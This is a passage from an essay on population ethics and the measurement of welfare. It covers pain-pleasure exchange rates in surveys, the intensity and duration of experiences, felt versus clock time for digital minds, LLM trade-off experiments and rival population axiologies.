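Nobody can be in severe pain and in full health at the same time, so at least one side of Dana's comparison has to come from memory or imagination. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) describes two methods that rely less on memory. Researchers can ask people at random moments how they feel, or ask them to go through the past day activity by activity. But catching rare extremes this way would take a very long time, and someone in agony is unlikely to fill in a survey.

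A person's present state also affects how they weigh pain. In a small study from 1984, Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked women about anaesthesia before, during and after childbirth. Many who had wanted to avoid it changed their minds during active labour, then preferred to avoid it again a month after the birth. The women knew the pain best during labour, but severe pain may also keep a person from considering other things they care about. We cannot tell from their answers which of the two preferences to use.

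People's choices may also reflect how strongly they want something rather than how good it feels. In *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, Shriver cites an experiment in which people preferred solutions containing a little morphine to plain saline, although they reported no extra pleasure. Experimenters have also made rats eat eagerly even though their facial expressions suggested they disliked the taste. Shriver thinks suffering, by contrast, always comes with a desire for it to end. If that is right, choices are a better guide to how bad pains are than to how good pleasures are.

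### How many happy people for each unhappy one

The effect of wording is easiest to see in surveys about whole populations. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans online to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always feel much as people do when they fall in love, while the rest always feel much as people do under torture. Respondents then said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better for this world to exist than not. The average answer was 76 per cent, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Other respondents judged how much of a single life would have to be happy, and their average was almost the same. Two further studies varied the intensity of the happiness and suffering.

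| Happiness and suffering in the imagined world | Respondents in the study | Average share of happy people required | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like falling in love; like torture | 474 | 76% | 3.1 |
| Both extreme | 356 | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | (same study) | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | (same study) | 62% | 1.6 |
| Both mild | (same study) | 65% | 1.8 |
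| Both mild, and equally intense | 278 | 62% | 1.6 |

The ratio of three to one might only mean that respondents thought torture was more intense than falling in love. In the study in the last row, Caviola and colleagues told respondents that the good and bad experiences were equally intense, and that the people in the imagined world would consider an hour of each exactly neutral overall. Respondents still wanted, on average, about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one, so they gave suffering some extra weight that the people in that world would not have given it for themselves. But 37 per cent of respondents gave it little or no extra weight, answering that 50 or 51 per cent of people needed to be happy, and 51 was the most common answer.

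The middle rows of the table are hard to reconcile with any fixed exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Respondents in that study saw a scale on which mild happiness was +1 and extreme suffering −100. Anyone who took these numbers literally and weighted happiness and suffering equally would have needed 100 mildly happy people for each person in extreme suffering. The average answer implies 4.5, so 4.5 units of happiness made up for 100 units of suffering, and k is 0.045. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, respondents wanted 1.6 people at +100 for each person at −1, which makes k about 160. No single k fits both answers. Perhaps respondents started from an even split and adjusted it somewhat, without calculating total happiness and suffering.

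Answering in percentages may also have kept the rates low. To express a rate of 1,000 to 1, a respondent has to write 99.9 per cent, and a respondent who thinks that no number of happy people is enough can only answer 100. Questions in other formats have produced much higher rates. In a pilot study, the same team asked 172 people to imagine a button that would create a new world containing ten people who generally suffer, and asked how many generally happy people the world would also need before they would push it. The median answer was 100 happy people for each one who suffers. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* mentions this pilot and a survey in which Tomasik asked 99 people whether they would accept one minute of extreme suffering in return for extra happy years of life. About 45 per cent said that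 no number of years would be enough.

Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman got even more extreme answers when they asked 14 people about a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Everybody refused to press it, and the fewest minutes of pleasure anyone would accept was 800. When the pleasure was spread over many people, one minute each, all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough. As Caviola and colleagues point out, a question about pressing a button concerns what someone is willing to do. A person may refuse to hurt a stranger and still think the world would be better if the pain and the pleasure both occurred. This difference cannot explain the refusals in Tomasik's survey, where respondents would have suffered the minute themselves.

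Small and Vast are better than Empty at any rate below 999 to 1, and rates of 3 to 1 and 100 to 1 are both well below that. Only the people who reject every rate would disagree that Small and Vast are better.

### Whether people's judgements are symmetric

Caviola and colleagues also found judgements that look symmetric. They asked 157 people to imagine a world of a million people who feel neither good nor bad, and then to add one person at either +100 or −100. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant that the world was equally good, the average was 5.06 for the happy person and 3.08 for the unhappy one. The distances of these averages from 4 did not differ by a statistically significant amount. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill cites this result as showing that people are as positive about creating a happy person as they are negative about creating an unhappy one.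 Critics reply that people in the same research required three happy people for each unhappy one.

Both results are real, but the seven-point scale was poorly suited to measuring how much suffering counts relative to happiness. Someone who thinks the unhappy life is fifty times as bad as the happy one is good can only tick "much worse" for one and "much better" for the other. Respondents also rated adding a person who feels nothing either way as a slight improvement, at 4.23 on average. Relative to that rating, the happy person scored 0.83 points higher and the unhappy person 1.15 points lower, although Caviola and colleagues found no significant asymmetry when they controlled for the preference for adding a neutral person.

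A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the research, doubts that respondents were answering the intended question. In the commenter's experience, it is very hard to get people to consider only a new life's value to the person who lives it, and not its effects on parents or society. This might explain why even a neutral person seemed to be an improvement. It would also affect the symmetry, since respondents may have counted the effects on a happy child's parents as well as on the child.

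In 2019, the economist Dean Spears asked a more indirect question. He described a couple considering whether to have another child, and respondents judged which facts about the child's life were relevant. Nearly 75 per cent thought it mattered both whether the life would be full of happiness and whether it would be full of suffering. Only 15 per cent thought just the suffering mattered. So most people apparently see some value in creating happy lives, but Spears did not ask how much, and many of those 75 per cent may still give suffering more weight.

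### How far intensities spread

These surveys don't show how much stronger "extreme" suffering is than mild pain. On a scale from 0 to 10, the worst pain scores only ten times as high as a pain of 1. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue that such a scale hides most of the range of intensity. They hypothesize that the most intense pains and pleasures are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and occur often enough to matter for policy.

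To test it, they asked people online about the most intense and second most intense pains and pleasures they could remember. Ninety-seven people gave usable replies. They scored each experience from 0 to 10 and then said how many times more intense the first was than the second. The median answer was two, for both pains and pleasures, and some people gave ratios of 50 or more. Scores of 10 and 8, for example, imply that the first experience was 1.25 times as intense as the second, but 86 per cent of respondents gave a higher ratio for their pains than their scores implied, and 88 per cent did so for their pleasures. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people use most of the scale evenly but squeeze a very wide range of experiences in near the top.

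They also simulated people who remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences each. In one version, the intensities followed a normal distribution, in which extremes are rare. In the other, they followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. The lognormal version fitted the respondents' ratios better.

These answers are rather weak evidence for a hundredfold range. If each experience were half as intense as the one above it, seven steps would cover a factor of 128. But when a distribution has a long upper tail, the gap between the top two experiences tends to be the widest, so we can't assume that the gaps further down are as large. Exaggeration could produce the same pattern. A person who says "fifty times worse" may mean only "much worse", and we can't tell from the answers alone whether the long tail comes from what people feel or from how they use numbers. Many respondents clearly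 struggled with the task. Of the 77 people whose ratios for pain were usable, 12 had given their second most intense pain a higher score than their most intense one. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy tried to be cautious, for instance by leaving out ratios of 100 or more, and they recommend a larger survey with checks for exaggeration.

Some pain specialists also believe that pains vary widely in strength. Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings from personal experience, said that ten honey bee stings equal one harvester ant sting, and that ten harvester ant stings equal one bullet ant sting. These ratios may be judgements about how many small pains are as bad as a large one, which would make them exchange rates rather than measurements of strength.

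The range of intensities greatly affects any sum of pains. Suppose a population has 1,000 mild pains, each of size 1, for every extreme pain. An extreme pain of size 10 would add 1 per cent to the total, while one of size 1,000 would double it. But finding that pains and pleasures have equally wide ranges would not determine k, because each respondent compared pains only with pains and pleasures only with pleasures.

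### Hardware that feels as much as possible

Human experience may be a poor guide to designed minds. Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagines computer hardware running conscious programs designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. Shulman calls this hardware *hedonium* and the equivalent for pain *dolorium*. A civilisation that spread through the galaxy and spent even a modest share of its resources on either would produce so much pleasure or pain that all human and animal life on Earth would barely affect a hedonistic utilitarian's total.

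Shulman's default expectation is that hedonium produces as many units of pleasure per joule as dolorium produces units of pain. Pleasure and pain both seem to require something like access to conscious reflection and connections to memory and decision-making, and there is no obvious reason why one should need more computation than the other. If so, a hedonistic utilitarian who gives equal weight to pleasure and pain can be optimistic about the future as long as it will contain moderately more hedonium than dolorium.

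Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has said what the units are. Until someone does, asking whether H equals D is like asking whether it takes more energy to produce a unit of fear, a "fearon", or a unit of pride, a "pridon".

Even with a unit, we could infer little about intensity from efficiency. The most efficient hardware might produce huge numbers of very mild pleasures, so H and D could be equal even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure. Knutsson adds that H and D do not reflect how hard the hardware is to develop, and dolorium might be much easier to invent than hedonium.

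Shulman claims that the symmetry seems to hold if we use data such as people's choices and the number of neurons involved. Knutsson asks how such data could support it, since a neuron count, like a hedonimeter reading, can't be used to compare pleasure with pain until someone has decided which amounts of each are equal. People's choices do not obviously support Shulman either, because the average respondent in every study in the table above wanted more happiness than suffering.

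Shulman distinguishes the facts about hardware from the weight that people give to pain and pleasure. Suppose a civilisation uses 100 joules on hedonium for every 10 joules it uses on dolorium, and that the pleasure per joule of hedonium (H) and the pain per joule of dolorium (D) are both 1. The balance is 100 − 10 = 90. Someone who counts pain twenty times as heavily gets 100 − 200 = −100. Someone who gives both equal weight but thinks that D is twenty times H also gets −100. Shulman proposes to tell ordinary utilitarians from those who give more weight to pain by asking how much hedonium they would trade for how much dolorium. Knutsson points out that these two people would give the same answer, so we could not tell from their answers which one gives more weight to pain and which one has a different view of the engineering.

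How much hedonium and dolorium there would be is also uncertain. One commenter on Shulman's post argued that the two amounts would probably rise together. If a powerful group wanted to fill space with hedonium, its rivals could threaten to make dolorium to extort resources from it. If nobody powerful cared about pleasure or pain, competition would favour those who spent their resources on growth, and there might be little hedonium or dolorium.

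### Whether evolution makes pain look too important

Many people find it obvious that the worst pains are stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman has an evolutionary explanation. A deadly injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, whereas a single act of sex produces a few at most. Natural selection may therefore have made the pain of injury stronger than the pleasure of sex. A designer of artificial minds would not have to match the strength of feelings to their effects on reproduction, and could set pleasure to its maximum. So the pains and pleasures we know may be a skewed sample of what is possible, and Shulman expects that a person who had felt both extremes would give less extra weight to pain.

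Shriver cites psychologists' estimates that negative feelings affect people about three times as strongly as positive ones, including a finding by Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada that people need 2.9 positive feelings for each negative one to flourish. That threshold came from a mathematical model that the journal withdrew in 2013. Even a sound ratio of this kind would measure how many more good feelings than bad ones people have when they are doing well, not how many good feelings it takes to make up for a bad one.

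The blogger Gwern suggested another reason to expect an asymmetry. Far more arrangements of a body are deadly than healthy, and it is easy to cause horrific pain by stimulating a nerve but hard to cause intense pleasure. If pain is tied to disorder, pleasure may always be harder to produce. Shulman replied that pain is tied to disorder in animals because evolution used it to signal damage, and that artificial minds need not work the same way.

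In the Center for Reducing Suffering's reply to this argument, Magnus Vinding largely accepts that avoiding death mattered more to our ancestors than any single success, but he doubts that this explains away the extra weight people give to suffering. Some people report still prioritizing suffering when they compare a mild pain with a much more intense pleasure. The meditator Roger Thisdell has experienced many kinds of unusual bliss, yet denies that pleasure is a positive good at all. If weak pleasures had misled these people, strong ones should have changed their minds. But these people are few and not a random sample, and others with similar experiences may draw the opposite conclusion.

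Vinding also argues that the uncertainty applies to suffering as much as to happiness, since most of us are as unfamiliar with the worst suffering as with the greatest happiness. And evolution may have given us biases in the other direction. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks that people have a deep "existence bias" and will do almost anything to go on living. Such a bias would tempt us to believe that happiness makes up for suffering, because otherwise we might find it hard to justify our own existence.

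Shulman's argument weakens the inference from the pains and pleasures that humans have to the ones that are possible. Mathison's comparison of burns with a massage, for example, is about human bodies. This gives us a reason to distrust the evidence for an asymmetry, but it isn't evidence for symmetry. We also can't assume that designers will be free to choose what future minds feel. Vinding notes that if those minds have to compete, intense suffering might motivate them as effectively as it motivated our ancestors.

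### Trade-offs that language models make

Some AI systems can already answer questions about pain and pleasure, though they may not have minds. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which nine language models chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In one version, the prompt said that choosing 3 would also cause a momentary pain, and in another that choosing 2 would also bring a momentary pleasure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up the extra point to avoid pain once the stated pain was strong enough, but never gave it up for pleasure. GPT-4o gave it up for both reasons. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain however mild it was. Command R+ mostly avoided pains that the prompt called "extremely intense", but went back to maximising points when the prompt called them "excruciating".

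Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain and pleasure with outcomes that might matter more to an AI, such as deletion, reduced computing power or free time. They found coherent trade-offs in only 5 of 48 combinations of model and outcome, and no detectable trade-off in 26.

More recent models' answers also depend on how the question is asked. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose small sums of money. When each outcome came in a separate prompt, Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale and equally large losses only about halfway to the bottom. Taken alone, these ratings would suggest that a loss counts half as much as a gain. Two other models also showed a bias towards gains, but it disappeared when they rated all the outcomes together, and in one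 of them it became a slight bias towards losses.

It is also unclear what such ratings measure. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, discusses a study in which Ren and colleagues showed 56 AI models pairs of conversations, presented as their own, and asked which had made them happier. Larger models gave more consistent answers. Williams argues that such tests do not distinguish anything like pleasure or pain from mere preferences, judgements about what is good, or role-play.

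A language model learns from human writing about pain and pleasure, and its developers then train it further to respond in ways they want. If it gives the same exchange rate as most people, its answer may simply reflect what they wrote, so it is not independent support for theirs. If it gives a different rate, the difference may come from its training or from the wording of the prompt. Even if a future model really felt pain and pleasure and always traded them at 5 to 1, we would learn only how that model weighs its own experiences. We would still have to decide whether to use the same rate for a human being, or for the 10<sup>16</sup> lives in Vast.

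## Counting duration

An exchange rate does not tell us how an hour of a feeling compares with a minute of it. Bentham's rule was to multiply intensity by duration. A pain eight times as intense as another and twice as long is then sixteen times as bad. Because feelings change from moment to moment, the general form of the rule is an integral. If *u*(*t*) is how good or bad a person feels at time *t*, positive for pleasure and negative for pain, the value of everything they feel between time 0 and time *T* is

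*V* = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *u*(*t*) d*t*

Suppose a migraine stays at −6 for two hours and then fades steadily to zero over the next hour. Its value is −6 × 2 − ½ × 6 × 1 = −15. Five hours with friends at +3 would exactly offset it.

The rule requires a ratio scale of intensity and makes three further assumptions. The first is that the value of a moment depends only on how that moment feels, so the order of the moments makes no difference. (Dread and relief still count, but only while the person feels them.) The second is that the tenth hour of an unchanging headache is exactly as bad as the first. The third is that there is one right clock for measuring the hours. We can use evidence to find out whether a headache really is unchanged after ten hours. If it is, whether the tenth hour should count as much as the first is a normative question.

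### What people remember of a pain

People looking back on a pain do not seem to use anything like this integral. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 seconds more while the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C. The order of the trials varied between students. All of them expected a third trial, and when they could choose which of the first two to repeat, 22 chose the longer one.

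The students also reported their discomfort throughout on a meter that went from 0 to 14. The reading was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 on average during the extra half-minute, to a level that was still distinctly unpleasant. By the integral, the long trial was worse, because it contained all the pain of the short one plus about 30 seconds at 7. But the average of the worst and last moments was about 8.4 for the short trial and about 7 for the long one. Psychologists call judging an experience by this average the *peak-end rule*, and failing to take its length into account *duration neglect*. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly, as the peak-end rule would predict. In a repeat without the meter, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

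Kahneman and colleagues also describe earlier studies with similar results. In one, patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedures took from 4 to 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on how bad patients said they were, either straight afterwards or a month later. In another, people read series of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given at five-minute intervals. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the only difference was five more minutes of discomfort.

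Later research supports the pattern. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between people's overall evaluations and the peak and end of the experience. Duration had essentially no effect. The average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did, but an average also ignores duration, since ten minutes at 5 and an hour at 5 have the same average. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, analysed 131,575 reports from 1,889 people in everyday life and found that peaks and ends also had a disproportionate influence there, though how much depended on the wording of the question.

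These findings are about how people judge a past pain, and duration could matter a great deal even if everyone neglected it. Most of the students knew which trial had been longer but didn't use that fact. One muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." None mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to keep a hand in the water. They call the choice a mistake, which requires the normative premise that adding pain to the end of an episode can only make the episode worse. This premise is much weaker than the integral, because someone who thinks each further minute counts for less than the one before can also accept it.

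A good memory can still be valuable. If a gentler ending to a colonoscopy spares the patient weeks of dread before the next one, the integral includes that dread too, so a few more minutes of mild pain may be worthwhile. Kahneman and colleagues raise a harder case, in which the extra pain improves the memory but has no other effect. Few patients would consent to it in advance, but patients who had experienced both versions would generally choose the longer one again. As with the women who changed their minds about anaesthesia during labour, we still have to judge which preference should count.

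### Long mild pains and short severe ones

If we use the integral, an hour of pain at intensity 100 is exactly as bad as 100 hours at intensity 1. People who work on the welfare of farmed animals disagree about comparisons like this. Cynthia Schuck-Paim and colleagues hold that preventing the most extreme pain is more urgent than relieving milder suffering of any duration. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk focus on the animals' everyday lives and pay less attention to transport and slaughter, because these are temporary. One writer calculated that if a chicken takes 30 seconds to die, the rest of her life, about 47 days, is 135,360 times as long. If we multiply intensity by duration, her death can matter more than the rest of her life only if an average second of dying is more than 135,360 times as bad as an average second before it.

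Many people think that multiplying intensity by duration undervalues severe pain. Mayerfeld compares two kinds of suffering, one four times as intense as the other, and would accept far more than four hours of the milder kind to avoid one hour of the worse. We can account for this by having badness grow faster than intensity. If it grows with the square of intensity, one hour of the worse suffering is as bad as 16 hours of the milder, and an hour at intensity 10,000 is as bad as 100 million hours at intensity 1, or about 11,400 years. On this view, some length of mild pain is still as bad as a short extreme one. Vinding goes further and holds that no amount of mild suffering could be as bad as extreme suffering, which amounts to a lexical threshold.

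Part of Mayerfeld's judgement could be factual. Researchers have found that as a painful stimulus gets stronger, its unpleasantness rises slowly at first and then faster, so doubling the heat of a probe may more than double how bad it feels. But Mayerfeld means the intensity of the suffering, not of the stimulus. Someone could also avoid the squaring by rescaling intensity, so that the worse suffering counts as 16 times as intense. Multiplying intensity by duration then gives the right answer for that trade, but it can still give the wrong answer for others. If one hour of the severe pain is as bad as 16 hours of the mild one, two hours should be as bad as 32, and a person might sincerely deny that.

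Health economists have found that some respondents would rather live in a severe state of ill health for a while than die at once, but would rather die than live in it for longer than that. This is hard to explain by multiplying a fixed daily value by the number of days, since a day in the state would then be worse than death if ten years were. One respondent said of severe states that a month would be tolerable but ten years would not. Perhaps the state gets harder to bear, in which case *u*(*t*) falls over time and the integral still works. Respondents may also want a few weeks to say goodbye, which has little to do with how the illness feels. A study that compared patients found that those who had been in a state of ill health for longer did not rate it as worse, but few of the patients were severely ill.

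Severity and duration interact in people's preferences, but we don't know by what formula. People also differ so much that an average may describe hardly anyone. Direct experiments, in which people or animals endure either a long mild pain or a short severe one, are hard to find.

Long-lasting pain can also do harm that we miss if we multiply only the pain by its duration. Severe chronic fatigue, unlike a slightly stiff neck, can make it impossible to see friends or enjoy a hobby. If *u*(*t*) covers everything a person feels, the integral already counts this harm, because the lost pleasures lower the total. The harm is then no reason to give duration extra weight once a pain is bad enough to crowd out pleasure, as some people conclude we should.

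### Which clock to use

Suppose a digital mind runs 1,000 times as fast as a human brain and is in pain for one hour of clock time. In that hour it may have as many thoughts and sensations as a human has in 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. Does it have an hour of pain or 42 days of it?

The answer could change the comparison between Small and Vast. Suppose everybody in Small lives for 80 years at human speed, while everybody in Vast is a digital mind that lives through 80 years of experience at 1,000 times that speed. Each life in Vast then takes about 29 days by the clock. If clock time counts, Vast is a thousand times as good as Small instead of a million times. At a million times human speed, the two would be equally good. Such speeds are conceivable because electronic circuits can pass signals millions of times as fast as neurons.

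Felt time might also affect the exchange rate. People report that time drags when they are in pain and passes quickly when they feel good. If an hour of pain feels like two hours and an hour of equally intense pleasure feels like half an hour, the pain counts four times as much when measured by felt time. This could explain Mayerfeld's judgement that intense happiness doesn't make up for equally intense suffering of the same length.

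Many writers assume without argument that felt time is what matters. Vacchablogga's blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) gives a short argument for this view. If two experiences are exactly alike for the people who have them, they have the same value. Five minutes of pain can feel exactly like ten if time seems to pass at different rates, so the two can be equally bad.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (*Noûs*, 2025), Mogensen argues that no known account of felt duration makes it plausible that how long an experience feels affects how good or bad it is. Felt duration can't just be a belief about how much time has passed, because someone who has been in pain for six minutes and thinks it was five is no better off for the error. So the experience itself has to differ, and Mogensen examines two theories of how.

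According to the first theory, time seems to slow down when we notice that events are unfolding slowly compared with our thoughts. This fits what people say about accidents. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the few seconds before the car stopped felt like five minutes. But Mogensen finds it implausible that a pain gets worse merely because the person's thoughts and memories move faster while it lasts. Faster thinking might make someone dwell on the pain and so feel it more intensely, but the pain would then be worse because of its intensity. The theory also has no unit for comparing very different minds. Asking whether a fly or a person has more thought in a second may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

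The second theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer the more frames it takes up. There is some evidence for frames. People looking at a spinning disc under steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films. Animals also differ in how fast a light can flicker before it looks steady. The limit is about 60 flashes a second for humans, 146 for the pied flycatcher, and more than 200 for some insects. But it is not obvious why more frames should mean more pain. A mind with continuous experience would have no frames to count. If we treated each unbroken stretch as a single frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for that mind than one second.

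Mogensen considers two ways in which the number of frames could matter. First, a mind with more frames might feel brief spikes of pain that a slower mind averages out, and if badness grows faster than intensity, the spikes make the pain worse. This does not apply to a steady pain, which has no spikes. Second, we might be briefly unconscious between frames. If each frame lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, then packing the frames more tightly fills more of an hour with pain, but it can make the hour worse by a factor of at most 1 + *y*/*x*, which is reached when no gaps remain. If frames and gaps are equally long, the limit is 2. For a mind to have a million times as much pain in an hour as we do, our own conscious moments would have to fill at most a millionth of our waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse because it took up more clock time.

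The most popular argument for counting felt time compares simulations of the same mind run at different speeds. Suppose scientists record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system during her life and later simulate it on a computer, once over several decades and once in under an hour. If the simulations are conscious, each copy has the same experiences as Simone and cannot tell how fast the computer is running. Their lives therefore seem equally good.

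Mogensen replies that experiences can be impossible to tell apart without being equally good or bad. Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second in one case and for two seconds in another. We can match every instant of the shorter pain with an instant of the longer one that feels just like it, yet the longer pain is clearly worse. This refutes the general principle that indistinguishable experiences are equally good or bad, but it doesn't count against felt time. The mind runs at the same speed in both cases, so the longer pain also lasts twice as long in felt time, and someone who uses felt time would agree that it is worse.

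Some people argue instead that the copies' lives are equally good because the computer carries out the same steps each time. Mogensen thinks this treats an omission from a model as a fact about minds. Standard models of computation leave out how long each step takes, but experience takes time, so he concludes that these models must be incomplete. In the comments on the working paper, *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2023), Michael St. Jules responds with an example of two physically identical brains, one of which goes through the same events twice as fast. He thinks any plausible theory should give their experiences the same value, whether or not minds are computers. Mogensen points out that the paper rejects only a bad argument for that conclusion, not the conclusion itself. The paper also makes no positive case for clock time, and Mogensen gives some credence to the idea that neither kind of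 duration matters fundamentally.

The most detailed reply is *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics. It asks readers to imagine taking off a headset in an arcade and discovering that their whole life so far was a game that lasted a few minutes. It then asks whether they could accept that all those years counted for only a few minutes of joy and suffering. The thesis accepts the first theory of felt time but suggests that Mogensen's example is misleading, because we picture a racing mind when we imagine faster thoughts. If everything in the mind sped up, including whatever does the perceiving, the world would seem to slow down, and it would be natural to say that the *subject* was going faster. We might then measure well-being per unit of subject. If *E*(*t*) is how good or bad the experience is and *T*′(*t*) is how fast the subject is running, the total is ∫*E*(*t*)*T*′(*t*)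 d*t* instead of ∫*E*(*t*) d*t*. For the fast mind in pain, *T*′ is 1,000.

The formula assumes that the subject is the stream of thoughts. Mogensen suggested to the thesis's author that we could just as well identify with our feelings, and the author admits this is a serious difficulty. The thesis's comparison with hormones seems stronger to me. A brain run at half speed takes twice as long to process the same amount of a hormone. Nobody would say that it had processed twice as much, so it is fair to ask why we should measure experience differently.

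Pauses are a problem for clock time too. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) quotes a puzzle from Derek Shiller about a computation paused for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience. Counting the pause as 1,000 years of pain would be absurd, so a defender of clock time should say that nobody feels anything during it. But a commenter on *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of the paper, notes that slowing down a computer chip usually just lengthens the wait between steps. If those waits don't count either, the slow copy of Simone has no more pain than the fast one, and the two clocks give the same result on such hardware. Whether a mind feels anything between steps is a factual question, though nobody knows how to answer it.

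If the two clocks measure different durations, choosing between them is a normative matter. In 2020, Jason Schukraft put the probability that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally at 70 per cent. Mogensen suggests 10 to 30 per cent, because of greater doubt that such differences matter morally, not that they exist. Mogensen's argument is a good reason to be less confident in felt time, but the arcade and the two brains are hard to dismiss. I would not rely on an estimate for Vast that held on only one of the two clocks.

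### Reliving the best moment

Someone who lived for a million years might have to choose between having many different wonderful experiences and repeating the best one over and over. If the best hour is worth 100 and the others 99 each, adding up value over time favours repetition, however long the life. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), by MacAskill, holds that most of us would clearly prefer variety, even if we were sure we would never get bored. MacAskill takes this to show that we value variety within a life for its own sake, and also uses it to support valuing variety across different beings.

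To accommodate this preference, we can let each repetition add less than the one before. If every repeat of the best hour is worth 90 per cent of the previous one, the total is 100 + 90 + 81 + …, which never exceeds 1,000. Eleven different hours at 99 each would then be better than any number of repeats. But this gives up the assumption that an hour's value depends only on how it feels. If the person remembers none of the earlier repeats, the thousandth feels exactly like the first, and a hedonist can argue that it is worth as much. Experiments could show how many people prefer variety and whether they do so because they fear boredom, but they could not show whether the hedonist is wrong.

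The same discount is much less attractive for pain. It would make the thousandth identical hour of torture far less bad than the first, even for a victim who had forgotten the other 999. Someone might discount only repeated pleasures, but would then need a reason for treating pain differently. By default, the Saturation View treats pleasure and pain alike, though MacAskill concedes that its implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept.

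It is also unclear what counts as a repeat. An hour of unchanging bliss consists of sixty identical minutes, so a discount for repetition could turn into a discount for duration. This complicates a thought experiment by Roger Crisp, in which a soul waiting to be born chooses between the 77-year life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster, which has only mild pleasure but lasts as long as the soul likes. Most people would choose Haydn's life. They may think no length of mild pleasure could match it, or they may not want to repeat the same experience forever.

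## Counting many beings

The oyster in Crisp's thought experiment feels its mild pleasure over one endless life. A world could contain just as much mild pleasure spread across a huge number of short lives, and anyone who prefers Haydn's life to the oyster's would have to decide whether it is also better than all those short lives together. The natural rule is again to multiply, which makes a million equally happy people a million times as good as one, and the happy lives in Vast a million times as good as those in Small. People disagree about this rule even when they consider only happy lives, where how they weigh pain makes no difference.

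Let *n* be the number of people who ever live and *T* their total lifetime welfare, where a life has zero welfare if it is exactly as good for someone as having no experiences. The *total view* ranks populations by *T*, and the *average view* ranks them by *T*/*n*. On a *critical-level view*, each person contributes their welfare minus a fixed level *c*, so a life below *c* makes the world worse even if it is happy. As a compromise, *variable-value views* multiply the average by a factor that grows with the population but levels off. *Bounded views* cap the combined value of everything, for example by using *T*/(*T* + *K*), which is ½ when *T* equals *K* and approaches 1 as *T* grows.

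| View | Value of a population | 10 people at 10 | 20 people at 8 | 1,000 people at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | *T* | 100 | 160 | 1,000 |
| Average | *T*/*n* | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Critical-level, *c* = 2 | *T* − 2*n* | 80 | 120 | −1,000 |
| Variable-value | (*T*/*n*) × *n*/(*n* + 10) | 5.0 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Bounded, *K* = 100 | *T*/(*T* + 100) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The constants are only examples, and we can't compare numbers in different rows. The average view favours the ten very happy people, the critical-level and variable-value views favour the twenty, and the total and bounded views favour the thousand. The bounded row has the same order as the total row because *T*/(*T* + 100) rises whenever *T* does. A bound of this kind never changes which of two certain outcomes is better, only how much better it is, which matters when there are risks.

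The case for the total view is that happiness is good for the person who has it, however many other people are happy. Chloe's wonderful life feels no less wonderful to her because a billion others have one too. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that any limit on the total value of happy lives must therefore come from the observer and not from the world. The view also has formal support, though some economists doubt the usual proofs because the assumptions look too strong. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) responds to them by using a new combination of weak assumptions to derive a family of rules, the simplest of which is to maximise the expected total.

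### The Repugnant Conclusion

In the table, a thousand people at 1 have ten times the total welfare of ten people at 10. No matter how many people have excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living has more total welfare. Parfit called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*, and many people reject the total view because of it.

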